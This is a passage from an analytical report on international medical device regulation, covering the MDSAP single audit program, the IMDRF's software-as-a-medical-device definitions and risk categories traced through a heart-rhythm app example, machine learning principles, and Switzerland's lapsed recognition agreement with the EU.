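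Only three firms had completed all the steps to full recognition. The regulators had planned to watch one audit per firm but raised this to three, and by the end of 2016 they had watched 16 in total. This was not much faster than the pace of the joint audits under the 1998 annex, but each audit under the single audit program served five regulators.

Results on the reports' usefulness were more mixed. Four of the five regulators judged whether 61 reports covering all five countries' rules could support their decisions. Canada did not, because it uses only the certificate. All four could use 36 of the reports, or 59%, against a target of 80%. Three of the four met the target, so a large part of the shortfall probably came from the fourth, which the FDA did not name. Many of the failing reports became usable once the auditors supplied more information. The program then made the report template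 more specific and added instructions on sterile devices and technical documents.

The regulators had also planned a test in which several of them would evaluate the same reports. Their conclusions about the evidence and the grades were supposed to match at least 80% of the time. They dropped this test before the pilot ended. The FDA explained that each regulator reviews reports against different criteria, so consistent conclusions were not possible.

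This explanation is not entirely convincing. The test covered only the quality requirements that all the countries shared, and whether the evidence supported the auditor's findings and grades. Regulators with different laws should be able to agree on that most of the time, and if they can't, they are not applying the common scale in the same way. The pilot therefore showed that regulators can use the same report, but not that they interpret it in the same way.

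### Canada makes the program compulsory

The regulators had hoped that about 330 manufacturers' sites would join the pilot, but only 161 did. The FDA called participation "the primary challenge" of the program.

Health Canada had already announced in December 2015 that MDSAP would replace its older scheme. From 2019, manufacturers of class II, III and IV devices would need an MDSAP certificate to keep selling in Canada. About 330 sites had joined by mid-2017. According to Ishibashi's quarterly figures, the number of sites passed 3,700 less than two years later, around the time the requirement took effect. It reached 7,357 in mid-2025, and the FDA counted 7,646 active sites in March 2026. Auditors carried out 31,426 audits between January 2018 and May 2025.

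Participation grew this much in two years after hardly anyone had volunteered in the previous three, which is strong evidence that making the audit mandatory caused the growth. Canada could do this fairly easily because its manufacturers already had to pay private firms for quality audits. They mostly had to change the type of audit, and could often keep the same firm.

A company that joined for its Canadian licence had to include every other member country where it sold its devices, so the FDA and the Japanese regulator also gained reports on companies that might never have volunteered. This probably solved the shortage of volunteers that had held up the 1998 annex.

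It is less clear how many companies would stay if Canada dropped the requirement. The number of sites has roughly doubled since 2019, which suggests some companies see other benefits. But 47% of the sites in the FDA's 2026 count are not registered with the agency, so they are very unlikely to have joined to avoid FDA inspections.

Brazil may follow Canada in requiring MDSAP participation. Its regulator already bases 65% of the manufacturing certificates it publishes on MDSAP, as Levy and colleagues report, and has put a requirement for foreign manufacturers on its agenda for 2026 and 2027. The change would first need a public consultation and the approval of the regulator's board.

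### Cost and audit length

Small companies complained early. Ramaley (2017), in *MDSAP's Final Pilot Report*, published in the trade magazine *Quality Digest*, argued that the program pursued confidence in certificates at too great a cost. Ramaley, who worked for the manufacturer Aseptico, noted that only 10% of Canada's 3,300 manufacturers had signed up even though the deadline was approaching.

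In a comment on the article, a reader from a company with 25 employees said an auditing organisation had quoted seven audit days for the first year and 5.5 for each surveillance audit. This was more than twice as many days as for an ordinary ISO 13485 certificate, at double the cost. The total over three years would be 18 days, at least nine more than the ordinary certificate requires. The company would avoid visits from the American and Australian regulators, but these came only every three or four years. It decided to give up its Canadian licence instead.

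Another reader, from a company with 45 employees, replied that the company had received a quote of $36,000 and obtained both certificates within six months. Two anonymous comments can't establish a typical price. FDAnews' 2019 slides, *Case for Quality Update*, put the cost of an FDA or MDSAP assessment much higher, at $140,000 to $350,000, but they combine the two kinds of assessment and compare them with a cheaper appraisal scheme that was then in a pilot.

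The FDA replies to such complaints that MDSAP adds no requirements to those already in force, and that an audit will generally take no longer than the five regulators' separate audits and inspections combined. This is a fair answer for a company that sells in all five countries and gets regular visits from each regulator, but it does not help a small company that sells in two of them and is rarely inspected.

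In a 2024 Japanese survey, 85% of organisations said that MDSAP had let them reduce on-site audits, but only 67.5% saw a cost benefit, even though Japan's regulator readily accepts MDSAP reports.

### Why the European Union is still an observer

A German manufacturer that sells in the EU and Canada needs a notified body's audit for the EU and an MDSAP audit for Canada. Often the same firm can do both, since BSI, DEKRA and several other auditing organisations also have notified bodies. European manufacturers therefore want the EU to become a full member of MDSAP. Their trade associations argue that this would reduce duplicate work and complexity and get devices to patients sooner, according to Bouchra.

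The main obstacle to the EU becoming a full member is legal. Full members commit to using MDSAP audits in their own systems, but the EU's device regulation requires the notified body to audit the manufacturer itself before issuing a certificate, and at least once a year afterwards. The law gives the Commission no power to accept an audit by a firm recognized by the FDA, Health Canada and their partners. EU guidance from 2020 lets notified bodies take MDSAP reports into account when they plan their surveillance audits, but they remain responsible for doing those audits.

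Membership of MDSAP would also change who supervises the EU's auditors. National authorities now monitor the notified bodies, with the Commission and experts from other member states taking part. If the EU relied on MDSAP, it would share that control with the four or five other governments on the programme's council. The two systems are currently separate, and the FDA expects that a notified body that failed an MDSAP assessment would probably keep its European status, although European authorities might hear about the failure and look into it. Most of the 51 notified bodies are not MDSAP auditing organisations and could lose work to those that are.

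Confidentiality is another obstacle. Audit reports describe how a company makes its products, and the five members exchange them in full through a secure database. The EU would probably need arrangements with each member that cover the Commission and 27 national authorities. The letters that the FDA and the Commission exchanged in 2007 are narrower. But this looks like the easiest of the three obstacles, since American and European medicines regulators agreed on a confidentiality arrangement in 2003, long before they recognised each other's inspections.

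The EU has started the technical work. At the program's forum in Kyoto in June 2026, EU representatives reported on a comparison of MDSAP with the European rules and on a single report template for both, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026). The association asked manufacturers to let EU officials watch combined audits and warned that the work would still take time. It does not belong to a new industry group that advises on the program, because the EU is only an observer. The United Kingdom and South Korea have shown interest in full membership.

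The section on international cooperation planned for the EU's device reform could remove the legal obstacle, but the Parliament and the Council have not agreed on a text. Until they do, the EU can prepare for combined audits but can't replace its own audits with MDSAP's.

### Which came first, the standard or the audit?

The FDA's new quality regulation, based on ISO 13485, took effect in February 2026 after a two-year transition. FDA slides published by IMDRF (2026) describe its aim as bringing the agency closer to international practice. The shared audit began years earlier, as a pilot in 2014 and a full program in 2017.

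The regulators agreed on a reference text before they agreed on a shared audit. The GHTF based its 2012 grading system on the 2003 edition of ISO 13485, and the FDA ran its own early voluntary pilot that accepted audit reports against that edition. When the five regulators wrote the MDSAP manual, they organized it around the standard and listed each country's differences beside it. The manual matched sections of the FDA's regulation to clauses of the standard, so American law could stay as it was. The United States made the standard part of its law only after the shared audit was in place.

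The audit plausibly helped bring about the change in American law. By 2024, when the FDA published the new rule, it had received thousands of reports from auditors who had checked companies against both ISO 13485 and the existing American regulation. Those reports could have shown the agency how little the two differ in practice. But the FDA also had other reasons to change the rule, such as the wide use of ISO 13485 by foreign regulators and manufacturers, so the timing is weak evidence that the audit contributed.

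The program has already revised its audit manual to reflect the new regulation. NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* describes the revision as further harmonisation rather than a relaxation. Auditors now expect a company's ISO 13485 processes to meet the FDA's requirements directly, so a company that still runs a separate system for the FDA has to merge the two.

A common standard does not by itself lead to a common audit. European notified bodies have long audited manufacturers against ISO 13485, but the EU is still an observer in the Medical Device Single Audit Program. The United States joined the program more than a decade before it wrote the standard into its law.

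## Shared definitions and risk categories for medical software

The single audit program checks how a manufacturer works and leaves the review of each product to national regulators. Regulators also tried to align part of that review for software. Between 2013 and 2017, the IMDRF published four documents that define medical software, sort it by risk, apply quality management to it and explain how to gather clinical evidence for it. Most members say they follow the definition in full, but fewer say so about the risk categories. The same heart app still faces different requirements in Europe and the United States.

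### What counts as software as a medical device

Legislators wrote device laws mainly with physical objects in mind. Whoever reviews a pacemaker also reviews the software inside it. By 2013, manufacturers were also selling programs that ran on ordinary phones and computers and helped doctors make decisions, and some regulators had developed their own ways of handling them. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013), which regulators call N10, gave them a common definition of such software.

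N10 defines software as a medical device (SaMD) as software intended for one or more medical purposes that it fulfils "without being part of a hardware medical device". The IMDRF took its list of medical purposes from the GHTF, and the list includes diagnosing, monitoring and treating disease, supporting life and controlling conception. A program has a medical purpose if its manufacturer intends it to, and regulators may infer that intention from advertising as well as from the instructions. A company that calls its app a fitness tool in the manual but advertises it as a way to detect heart disease has probably given it a medical purpose.

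Software falls outside the definition if a hardware device needs it to do its job, or if its purpose is to drive a hardware device. The IMDRF gave these examples a year later, in its document on risk:

| Counts as SaMD | Does not count |
|---|---|
| An app that shows MRI images on an ordinary smartphone for diagnosis | Software that controls the motor of an infusion pump |
| A program that diagnoses a condition using the motion sensor in a consumer camera | Software that controls a pacemaker |
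| Treatment planning software that supplies settings to a radiation machine | Software that encrypts data from a medical device |
| Software that helps detect breast cancer, running on a general-purpose computer inside the imaging machine | Software for booking appointments or making video calls |

The breast cancer software counts as software as a medical device even though it runs inside a medical device, presumably because the machine can take images without the software. Regulators still review the infusion pump's software, but as part of the pump.

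The definition of software as a medical device (SaMD) inherits a weakness from the GHTF's definition of a medical device, which has a note listing products that only some countries regulate as devices. These include disinfectants, aids for people with disabilities and products for in vitro fertilisation. Regulators that share the SaMD definition can therefore still disagree about whether a particular program has a medical purpose.

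### Four risk categories

N10 covers both a program that identifies strokes on brain scans and one that stores old blood pressure readings, which need different amounts of scrutiny. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), known as N12, sorts such programs by two factors.

One factor is the patient's condition. In a critical situation, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. In a serious one, a wrong result could lead to an unnecessary biopsy or lasting harm, but there is normally time to notice the error. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment.

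The other factor is what people do with the software's output. Software treats or diagnoses if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives clinical management if it helps a doctor reach a diagnosis or choose the next test or treatment. It informs clinical management if it only gathers useful information and triggers no immediate action. Combining the two factors gives four categories, of which IV has the greatest impact on patients:

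| What the software does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

The stroke software is in Category IV. An app that listens for interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper is in Category III, an insulin dose calculator is in Category II, and the software that stores blood pressure readings is in Category I. Software for the same disease can fall into different categories depending on its role. A program that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant is in Category IV, while one that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth to help a doctor decide is in Category III.

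Two further rules can raise software's risk category. If the manufacturer says its software can be used for several conditions, the highest of their categories applies. If lay people will use it for a serious condition without specialist support, the condition counts as critical.

The software's technology has no effect on its risk category, so a short formula and an opaque neural network with the same purpose belong in the same one. The IMDRF acknowledged that the software's transparency and the platform it runs on matter for safety, but it treated them as design considerations for the manufacturer.

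Some of those involved expected the categories to feed into the law. Patel (2014), who chaired the working group, listed among its goals a framework that regulators could use to build common controls into their own approval routes or classifications. When the draft came out that April, the device lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson told Health Data Management (*Global Regulators, Stakeholders Draft 'Software as a Medical Device' Framework*) that the framework's whole point was to help decide whether software belonged in the American Class I, II or III. But the final text states that N12 is not a regulatory classification and does not imply that countries' classification rules will converge. The IMDRF compared its categories to the grades used for laser protection, which describe a hazard without setting legal duties.

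### One heart-rhythm app in three systems

Suppose a company makes a phone app that analyses a user's heartbeat for abnormal rhythms and reports them to the user's doctor, who makes the diagnosis.

N12 includes a very similar product among its examples, software that analyses heart rate data to help a clinician diagnose an abnormal rhythm. The IMDRF placed it in Category II because the software drives clinical management and the condition is serious but not critical, since treatment is not normally urgent.

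In the European Union, manufacturers must classify medical software under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause serious harm. It is in class IIb if they could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that only monitors the body is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

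According to European Commission guidance from 2019, legislators introduced Rule 11 partly to mirror the IMDRF's framework. A table in the guidance matches Category IV to class III, Category III to class IIb, and Categories II and I to class IIa. Under that table, the IMDRF's heart software belongs in class IIa.

But the same guidance puts the heartbeat app in class IIb and matches it to IMDRF Category III. The Commission and the IMDRF agree that the app drives clinical management, so the Commission must regard an abnormal heart rhythm as a critical condition, whereas the IMDRF regarded it as serious. The IMDRF's rule about lay users does not explain the difference, because the app reports to a physician. Either view is defensible, since some abnormal rhythms kill within minutes and others cause little trouble for years.

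The Commission's label for the app, "Category III.i", causes more confusion because in N12 it means software that treats or diagnoses a serious condition, while in the Commission's table it means software that drives clinical management of a critical condition.

In the United States, software that detects abnormal heart rhythms is in Class II, a class that N12's grid does not determine. The FDA created a classification for consumer apps of this kind in 2018, when it authorised an electrocardiogram app for the Apple Watch. Later manufacturers can use the 510(k) route.

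| System | Where the app falls | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| IMDRF | Category II | Nothing, because the category has no legal force |
| EU, following the Commission's table | Class IIa | Obtain a notified body's certificate; update its safety report at least every two years |
| EU, following the Commission's example | Class IIb | Obtain a notified body's certificate; update its safety report at least every year |
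| United States | Class II | Obtain a 510(k) clearance letter from the FDA |

The number two appears in all four rows but means something different in each system. In Europe, the choice between IIa and IIb matters most to a company with many products, because the notified body samples class IIb devices from narrower groups and so examines more of them. A company with only one app would have its documents checked in either class.

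The gap between Europe and the United States is wider. A private body assesses the app in Europe, while a government agency does so in the United States. The European certificate expires, but an FDA clearance does not. Moving the app from IIb to IIa would not change these differences.

A change in the stated purpose can also move a product to a much higher or lower risk class. The Commission assigns class I to an app that calculates fertile days to help a couple conceive and class IIb to software for contraception, though both could do the same calculation. The heartbeat app would probably drop to class IIa if the company sold it only for routine readings at home.

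A May 2025 working draft of the Commission's update to this guidance, published by the industry association Pharma Deutschland, kept both the table and the heartbeat example, so the mismatch remained at least until then. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced the release of the revised guidance in June 2025.

Regulators differ even on which software counts as a medical device. The IMDRF's example of Category I software, which stores blood pressure readings for a doctor to review later, may not be a device in Europe, because the European Commission's guidance requires medical software to do more than store, archive, transmit or search data.

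### Quality and clinical evidence

The other two documents in the series concern how the manufacturer works. N23 (2015) applies quality management to software. As FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* summarises it, a manufacturer needs leadership with adequate resources, support processes covering the software's whole life, and a suitable process for each stage from design to withdrawal. A small company may run simpler processes than a large one.

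IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), or N41, sets out three questions that a manufacturer should answer with evidence. For the heart app, they would be roughly:

1. **Valid clinical association.** Is the pattern that the app looks for really a sign of an abnormal heart rhythm?
2. **Analytical validation.** Does the app process the sensor's signal correctly and give the same answer each time?
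3. **Clinical validation.** When the intended users rely on the app in ordinary care, does it help doctors find the condition?

An app can pass two of these and fail the third. The pattern it relies on may be medically sound and its code free of errors, but it may perform badly on people who are walking around because it was designed around hospital patients lying still.

The IMDRF lets manufacturers answer the third question with existing studies if they can justify applying those studies to their software. It recommends more evidence and more independent review for riskier software. N41 sets no minimum number of patients and no pass mark, so two regulators could ask the same three questions about the app and disagree about whether the answers are good enough.

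### What regulators say they have adopted

The IMDRF implementation report of 1 September 2026, in which regulators grade themselves, also covers these documents. "Implemented" means that a regulator follows all the relevant elements of the document. "Partly implemented" means that it leaves some out or applies the document to fewer products. The table counts the 12 members but not the report's two official observers, Argentina and Saudi Arabia.

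| Document | Implemented | Partly | Not implemented or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of SaMD (N10, 2013) | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Risk categories (N12, 2014) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management for software (N23, 2015) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Clinical evaluation (N41, 2017) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Machine learning terms (N67, 2022) | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Software characterisation (N81, 2025) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Machine learning principles (N88, 2025) | 9 | 1 | 2 |
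| Common submission format, except for diagnostic tests (N9) | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Nine of the 12 members follow the definition completely, and Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom follow it in part.

The United States, Canada and Japan have implemented the whole definition but only part of the risk framework. South Korea and the United Kingdom have partly implemented both. The American position makes sense because the FDA already sorts devices into three classes with legal duties attached, and N12's four categories don't fit neatly into them.

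The common submission format, a standard table of contents for manufacturers' files, has been the least widely adopted. Australia, the European Union, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have not implemented it at all. Adopting it, or the version for diagnostic tests, would change how a regulator handles every application, whereas a regulator can adopt a definition just by citing it in guidance.

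The self-assessments probably overstate how much the documents have changed regulators' requirements. The United States reports N41 as implemented, and the FDA issued it as guidance. But the agency added that the guidance does not change its current expectations, including for submissions, and that its staff and manufacturers should not treat it as advice on specific cases. Saudi Arabia reports all four of the original documents as implemented, but its regulator, the SFDA, prefaced its version of them with a note that their principles do not reflect its regulatory requirements.

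The grades can also understate agreement. The United Kingdom marks the machine learning terms as not applicable, although its regulator helped write the machine learning principles, which rely on those terms.

### Why the 2025 document kept the risk categories

In January 2025 the regulators returned to software risk with IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), or N81. It has a wider scope than N12, covering any software that is a medical device or part of one, including the software inside a pacemaker.

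Twelve years after regulators began with a common definition of SaMD, the IMDRF acknowledged in N81 that the term had come to cover a more diverse range of software and that jurisdictions interpreted it differently. It therefore used the broader term "medical device software" throughout the document.

N81 helps a manufacturer describe its software and work out how it could cause harm. The description starts with a statement of the intended use, which should cover:

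- the medical purpose and the disease or condition
- the patients, the users and the place of use
- any circumstances in which people should not use the software
- the inputs and outputs, and how they fit into the patient's care.

The manufacturer then adds details about the medical problem, the context of use, what the software does, and how the software will change.

For the heart app, such a description would record that adults use it at home, that it reads a pulse signal from a watch, that a doctor reviews each alert, and perhaps that it isn't meant for people with pacemakers. Those facts suggest particular harms, such as a missed alert or a needless hospital visit, but they don't establish whether the condition is "critical" or "serious", or which class the app belongs in. Each regulator assigns the class under its own law.

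This is why N81 could not replace N12. A regulator can apply N12's grid, Rule 11 or the FDA's classes to N81's description. Without N12, regulators would have no common grid for turning that description into a category. A new grid might also have reopened classification questions that each member's law has already settled. The Commission's guidance on Rule 11 also refers to N12's categories throughout.

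The European pharmaceutical industry federation (EFPIA) reported "widespread confusion" about how N81 relates to N12 in its comments on the draft, with some readers thinking that N81 replaced N12 (*IMDRF SaMD WG Comment Form*, 2024). EFPIA proposed a sentence saying that N81 supplements the older framework and is not intended to replace it. The final text includes that sentence almost word for word.

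EFPIA also objected to a passage denying that the document implied any convergence of rules, and wanted the IMDRF to add that it still aimed to establish harmonised concepts and vocabulary. The IMDRF added this but kept the denial and made it slightly stronger. The draft said the content was not regulation, while the final version says it is not regulation or guidance.

EFPIA also asked a harder question, about how N81 and N12 fit together for software that can learn after its release. N81 treats this ability as relevant to a program's risk, but N12's grid doesn't include it. N81 gives no advice on classification, so each regulator has to decide how much the ability to learn should count.

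### Machine learning

In machine learning, developers give a training algorithm many examples instead of writing all of a program's rules themselves. Given heart recordings that specialists have labelled, for example, the algorithm produces a model that can judge new recordings. N67, published in 2022, defines common terms for medical devices built this way. The IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) quotes several of them. A machine learning-enabled medical device is one that uses machine learning, wholly or in part, to achieve its intended medical purpose. The model is only the part that makes the predictions, so testing it alone does not test the whole device.

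N67 also defines validation. Machine learning engineers often use the word for tuning a model on data held back from training, while device regulators use it for evidence that the finished product meets its users' needs. An engineer could therefore unintentionally mislead a regulator by saying that a model had been validated when no patient or doctor had ever used it.

The machine learning principles began with three regulators. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator published ten guiding principles, as MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) records. In January 2025 the IMDRF adopted its own version as IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), or N88. The two sets are practically identical, according to Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software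 risk documents*. In brief, the principles are:

1. Understand the device's intended use, and involve experts from several fields throughout its life.
2. Follow good practice in software engineering, device design and security.
3. Use data that represent the patients the device is meant for.
4. Keep training data and test data independent of each other.
5. Choose a suitable reference standard, meaning the accepted "right answer" that the model's output is compared with.
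6. Fit the design of the model to the available data and the intended use.
7. Assess how people and the device perform together.
8. Test the device under clinically relevant conditions.
9. Give users clear information, including known limitations.
10. Monitor the device in use, and manage the risks of retraining it.

These rules are sensible, and some are quite specific. Under the fourth, for example, manufacturers should consider whether the training and test data share patients, hospitals or methods of collection. A heart app trained on recordings from the test patients would perform better in the test than it would with new users.

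None of the principles sets a pass mark. Suppose 1,000 people use the heart app and 20 of them have an abnormal rhythm. The app detects 19 of the 20 but also raises a false alarm for 2% of the other 980, or about 20 people, so roughly half of its alarms are wrong. One regulator might accept this because a doctor checks every alert. Another might insist on a false alarm rate of 1%, which would cut the wrong alarms to about a third of the total. Both regulators could have followed all ten principles and still disagree about how many needless appointments are acceptable for each case detected, a judgement the IMDRF left to them.

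N88 also does not say how regulators should approve updates. The tenth principle calls for controls when a manufacturer retrains a model, and the ninth says users should know the scope and timing of updates, but neither says whether the manufacturer needs permission first. N12 had already left this open for ordinary software. It lists changes such as a new feature or a modified algorithm and notes that some may be significant and others not, without saying which.

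Planned updates are a particular problem for machine learning because a manufacturer may want to retrain its model every few months. In December 2022, the US Congress passed a law that lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. In a country without such a rule, the manufacturer might have to hold back an update that users elsewhere already have, and the two groups would be using different models under the same name.

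The IMDRF's draft of April 2026 goes into more technical detail than N88. It covers a device from planning to withdrawal and lists common measures of performance. One of its examples shows why regulators would struggle to agree on a single threshold. The same model could power three thermometers, each needing a different kind of test. One displays a temperature in degrees, another reports "subnormal", "normal" or "fever", and a third answers only yes or no for fever.

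The draft also covers devices built on another company's general-purpose model, such as a large language model. It warns that the device's performance may worsen when the supplier changes that model, a risk the manufacturer does not fully control, and advises manufacturers to examine the supplier's record, version history and commitment to support.

The draft lets each jurisdiction apply "some or all" of these concepts, and the IMDRF again says the document does not imply any convergence of regulations.

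### Do shared words help without shared classes?

A manufacturer could reasonably complain that it has gained little from this work. Its heart app still needs a notified body's certificate in Europe and an FDA letter in the United States, and the manufacturer can't use the IMDRF's Category II to argue for a lower class in either place. On this view, the regulators agreed on terms because that was easy, and avoided the classes, thresholds and update rules that determine how much work a company has to do. The same complaint could apply to the written guidance that the Network of AI institutes has begun to issue.

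Shared wording can lead to changes in the law. The EU adopted its device regulation in 2017, less than three years after N12, and the Commission's account of Rule 11 shows that N12 influenced the rule. This is the best evidence that the documents matter, but it is limited. The EU merged two of N12's four categories, classed the heart app differently from the IMDRF and came no closer to the American classes.

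Shared terms also make a disagreement easier to locate. An official comparing the IMDRF's view of heart software with the Commission's can use N12 to trace the difference to a single judgement about whether an abnormal heart rhythm is critical or serious, instead of seeing only two different labels. The two sides could settle the difference by amending one example, though the mismatch remained in the 2025 draft.

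A third reply is that regulators need a common vocabulary before they can use each other's work. The IMDRF's reliance playbook suggests matching one country's risk classes to another's, which is much easier if both describe the product in the same terms. This benefit is still largely unproven, because the IMDRF counts how many regulators have adopted each document, not how many reviews the documents have saved.

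The complaint is mostly right about manufacturers, who would gain more from a common submission format than from another set of definitions. It is less convincing about regulators, who now have a common way to describe medical software and the beginnings of a common method for testing it. On the four-level scale, N10 and N67 provide shared vocabulary, while N41 and N88 outline a shared method but set no pass marks. None of the documents in the series commits a regulator to using another's test results.

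## Recognition lost and reliance chosen: Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Australia

Switzerland and the European Union accepted each other's device certificates for almost nineteen years, until the arrangement lapsed in May 2021 over a political dispute that had little to do with medical devices. Switzerland still accepts European certificates, but the EU no longer accepts Swiss ones. The United Kingdom has done much the same as Switzerland since Brexit, and Australia chooses to use approvals from several foreign regulators.

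### How the Swiss agreement lapsed

The mutual recognition agreement between Switzerland and the EU took effect on 1 June 2002, according to *MRA Switzerland*, from the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO). It covers products from lifts to medical devices, and one check in either place is enough for both markets. A Swiss body could check a hip implant against Swiss rules because these matched the EU's, whereas under the 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, a European body would have had to learn American rules. On the four-level scale, Switzerland and the EU shared decisions.

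Switzerland therefore had to keep its device law equivalent to the EU's. When the EU adopted a stricter device regulation in 2017, Switzerland revised its own law to match, and both took effect on 26 May 2021, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Medical devices legislation*. The treaty's device chapter also needed an update to cover the new rules, but the European Commission refused to make one.

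In late 2018 the EU told Switzerland that it would not update existing treaties until the two sides had initialled a wider framework agreement, which was to set common rules for updating their treaties, settling disputes and policing state aid. The EU did offer a limited change to the recognition agreement, with a transitional period, on 30 March 2021, but the two sides could not agree on it, according to *EU-Switzerland*, a notice on the GMP Compliance website. On 26 May the Swiss government announced that it would not sign the framework agreement. The same day, according to Casus Consulting, the Commission declared that the recognition agreement's benefits for devices under the new regulation "cease to apply as from today".

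The treaty chapter stopped working because one party would not update it, even though neither side had terminated the treaty and Swiss and European device law had just been aligned.

### What changed on 26 May 2021

A Swiss company that had been selling hip implants in Germany on a Swiss certificate now needed one from a notified body in the EU. It also had to relabel its products and appoint a representative in the EU to take on legal duties, including product liability. According to *EU-Switzerland*, even existing Swiss certificates lost their validity, and the two sides had not agreed on how to treat devices approved under the older rules.

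The trade association Swiss Medtech estimated that these requirements would cost the industry CHF 114 million at first and CHF 75 million a year after that. These costs were 2% and 1.4%, respectively, of the CHF 5.2 billion of devices that Switzerland exported to the EU each year. If the estimate was right, the lapse cost Swiss companies more than CHF 400 million in its first five years. The association thought the industry as a whole could manage the costs, and worried more that start-ups and foreign companies would put their headquarters in the EU.

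Imports were a more urgent problem for patients. Switzerland imported about CHF 6 billion of devices a year, half of them from the EU, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2021). On 19 May, a week before the lapse, the government amended its rules so that devices with EU certificates could stay on the Swiss market, according to a European Commission notice. Manufacturers in the EU had to appoint a Swiss representative, but in most cases had more than a year to do so. The government allowed this time to protect supplies, according to *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021* from Swissmedic, the Swiss device regulator.

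Some in the industry feared that foreign manufacturers would not take this trouble for such a small market. Swiss Medtech warned that the change could affect one in eight devices used in Switzerland, according to the law firm Streichenberg's *Verhältnis EU-Schweiz Medizinprodukte*. Swiss Medtech is an interested party, and its forecast does not show how many products hospitals lost. Exporters seem to have coped. Pfaff (2026), in *Swiss medtech firms sounds alarm about domestic industry*, reported that the industry considers itself successful abroad but is struggling at home.

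Swissmedic lost its access to the European device database, and the EU excluded Switzerland from its joint market surveillance. Switzerland therefore accepts the EU's certificates without access to everything European authorities know about the certified products. The Swiss government says this makes it harder to respond quickly to unsafe devices. To fill the gap, Switzerland requires companies to report serious incidents to Swissmedic. Since July 2026, it has also required them to register their products with the agency, with six months to comply.

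### The long way back to recognition

Exploratory talks on a new package of agreements began in March 2022. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Dispatch on the Switzerland-EU Package (Bilaterals III)* (2026) records that formal negotiations followed in March 2024 and ended in substance that December. On 24 February 2026, the Council of the EU announced its decision on signing, according to Chambers (2026), and the two sides signed on 2 March.

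The Swiss Federal Council's factsheet *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) explains what would change. Switzerland would have to integrate new EU legislation in the areas the agreement covers, though it could write its own provisions as long as they achieve the same result. In exchange, it would have a say while the EU drafts those laws and could take part in market surveillance. Either side could take an unresolved dispute to arbitration, which Switzerland could not do in 2021, when it thought the EU was wrong to withhold the update.

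These changes to the recognition agreement currently require no changes to Swiss law. But according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), the updated agreement will take effect only with the rest of the package, which amends 36 Swiss laws and creates three new ones. The package also covers politically harder subjects, such as immigration, state aid and electricity, so recognition of medical devices now depends on a vote that will be largely about other issues.

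The Council of States, the upper house of the Swiss parliament, backed the EU treaty package in principle by 29 votes to 15 in September 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026). It wants a compulsory referendum, which would need majorities of both voters and cantons, while the government prefers an optional one, which would need only a majority of voters, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026). In the lower house, the National Council, one committee voted 14–11 for the compulsory referendum and another voted 15–10 for the optional one, according to Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026). The full National Council is due to debate the package in the session that runs until 18 December, and the European Parliament must also consent.

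The agreements are signed but not ratified, and a referendum cannot be held before 2027. The EU still treats Switzerland as a third country for medical devices, five and a half years after the lapse.

### Accepting foreign approvals without a treaty

Switzerland accepts a European certificate without reviewing the device again. The IMDRF would call this one-sided recognition, which it counts as a form of reliance. Other regulators use the foreign approval as evidence but still make their own decision.

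**Britain and the CE marking.** When the United Kingdom left the EU's device system at the end of 2020, it planned to replace the CE marking with a British mark. It has postponed the switch several times. Under regulations made in 2023, Great Britain accepts devices certified under the older EU directives in most cases until their certificates expire or June 2028, whichever is sooner. It accepts devices that comply with the newer EU regulations until June 2030. In 2025 the British regulator, the MHRA, said it would consult on removing the time limits. Northern Ireland still applies EU device rules.

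In 2024 the MHRA also set out plans for a shorter route to the British market for devices already authorised by regulators such as those of Australia, Canada and the United States. This is closer to reliance in the strict sense, because devices would still undergo a British check.

Australian law lists the overseas regulators whose decisions the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) may use, including the FDA, Health Canada and the EU's notified bodies. According to the IMDRF, the criteria for the list include how comparable the overseas system is to Australia's, its expertise and its monitoring of devices after sale. A manufacturer submits the foreign approval as evidence when it applies to put a device on the Australian register. The TGA can still audit particular applications, and the device must meet Australian requirements. The IMDRF classes this as recognition, but the TGA keeps enough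 control over the decision that "shared evidence" describes it better.

Australia also has a mutual recognition agreement with the United Kingdom, under which each side accepts some of the other's certificates, so a country can use both mutual recognition and reliance.

In 2020, before recognition lapsed, Damian Müller, a member of the Swiss Council of States, submitted a motion calling for Switzerland also to accept devices from non-European systems with comparably strict requirements, especially those authorised by the FDA. Parliament passed it in November 2022, according to Swiss Medtech's *Grundsätze für die Umsetzung der Motion 20.3211* (2023).

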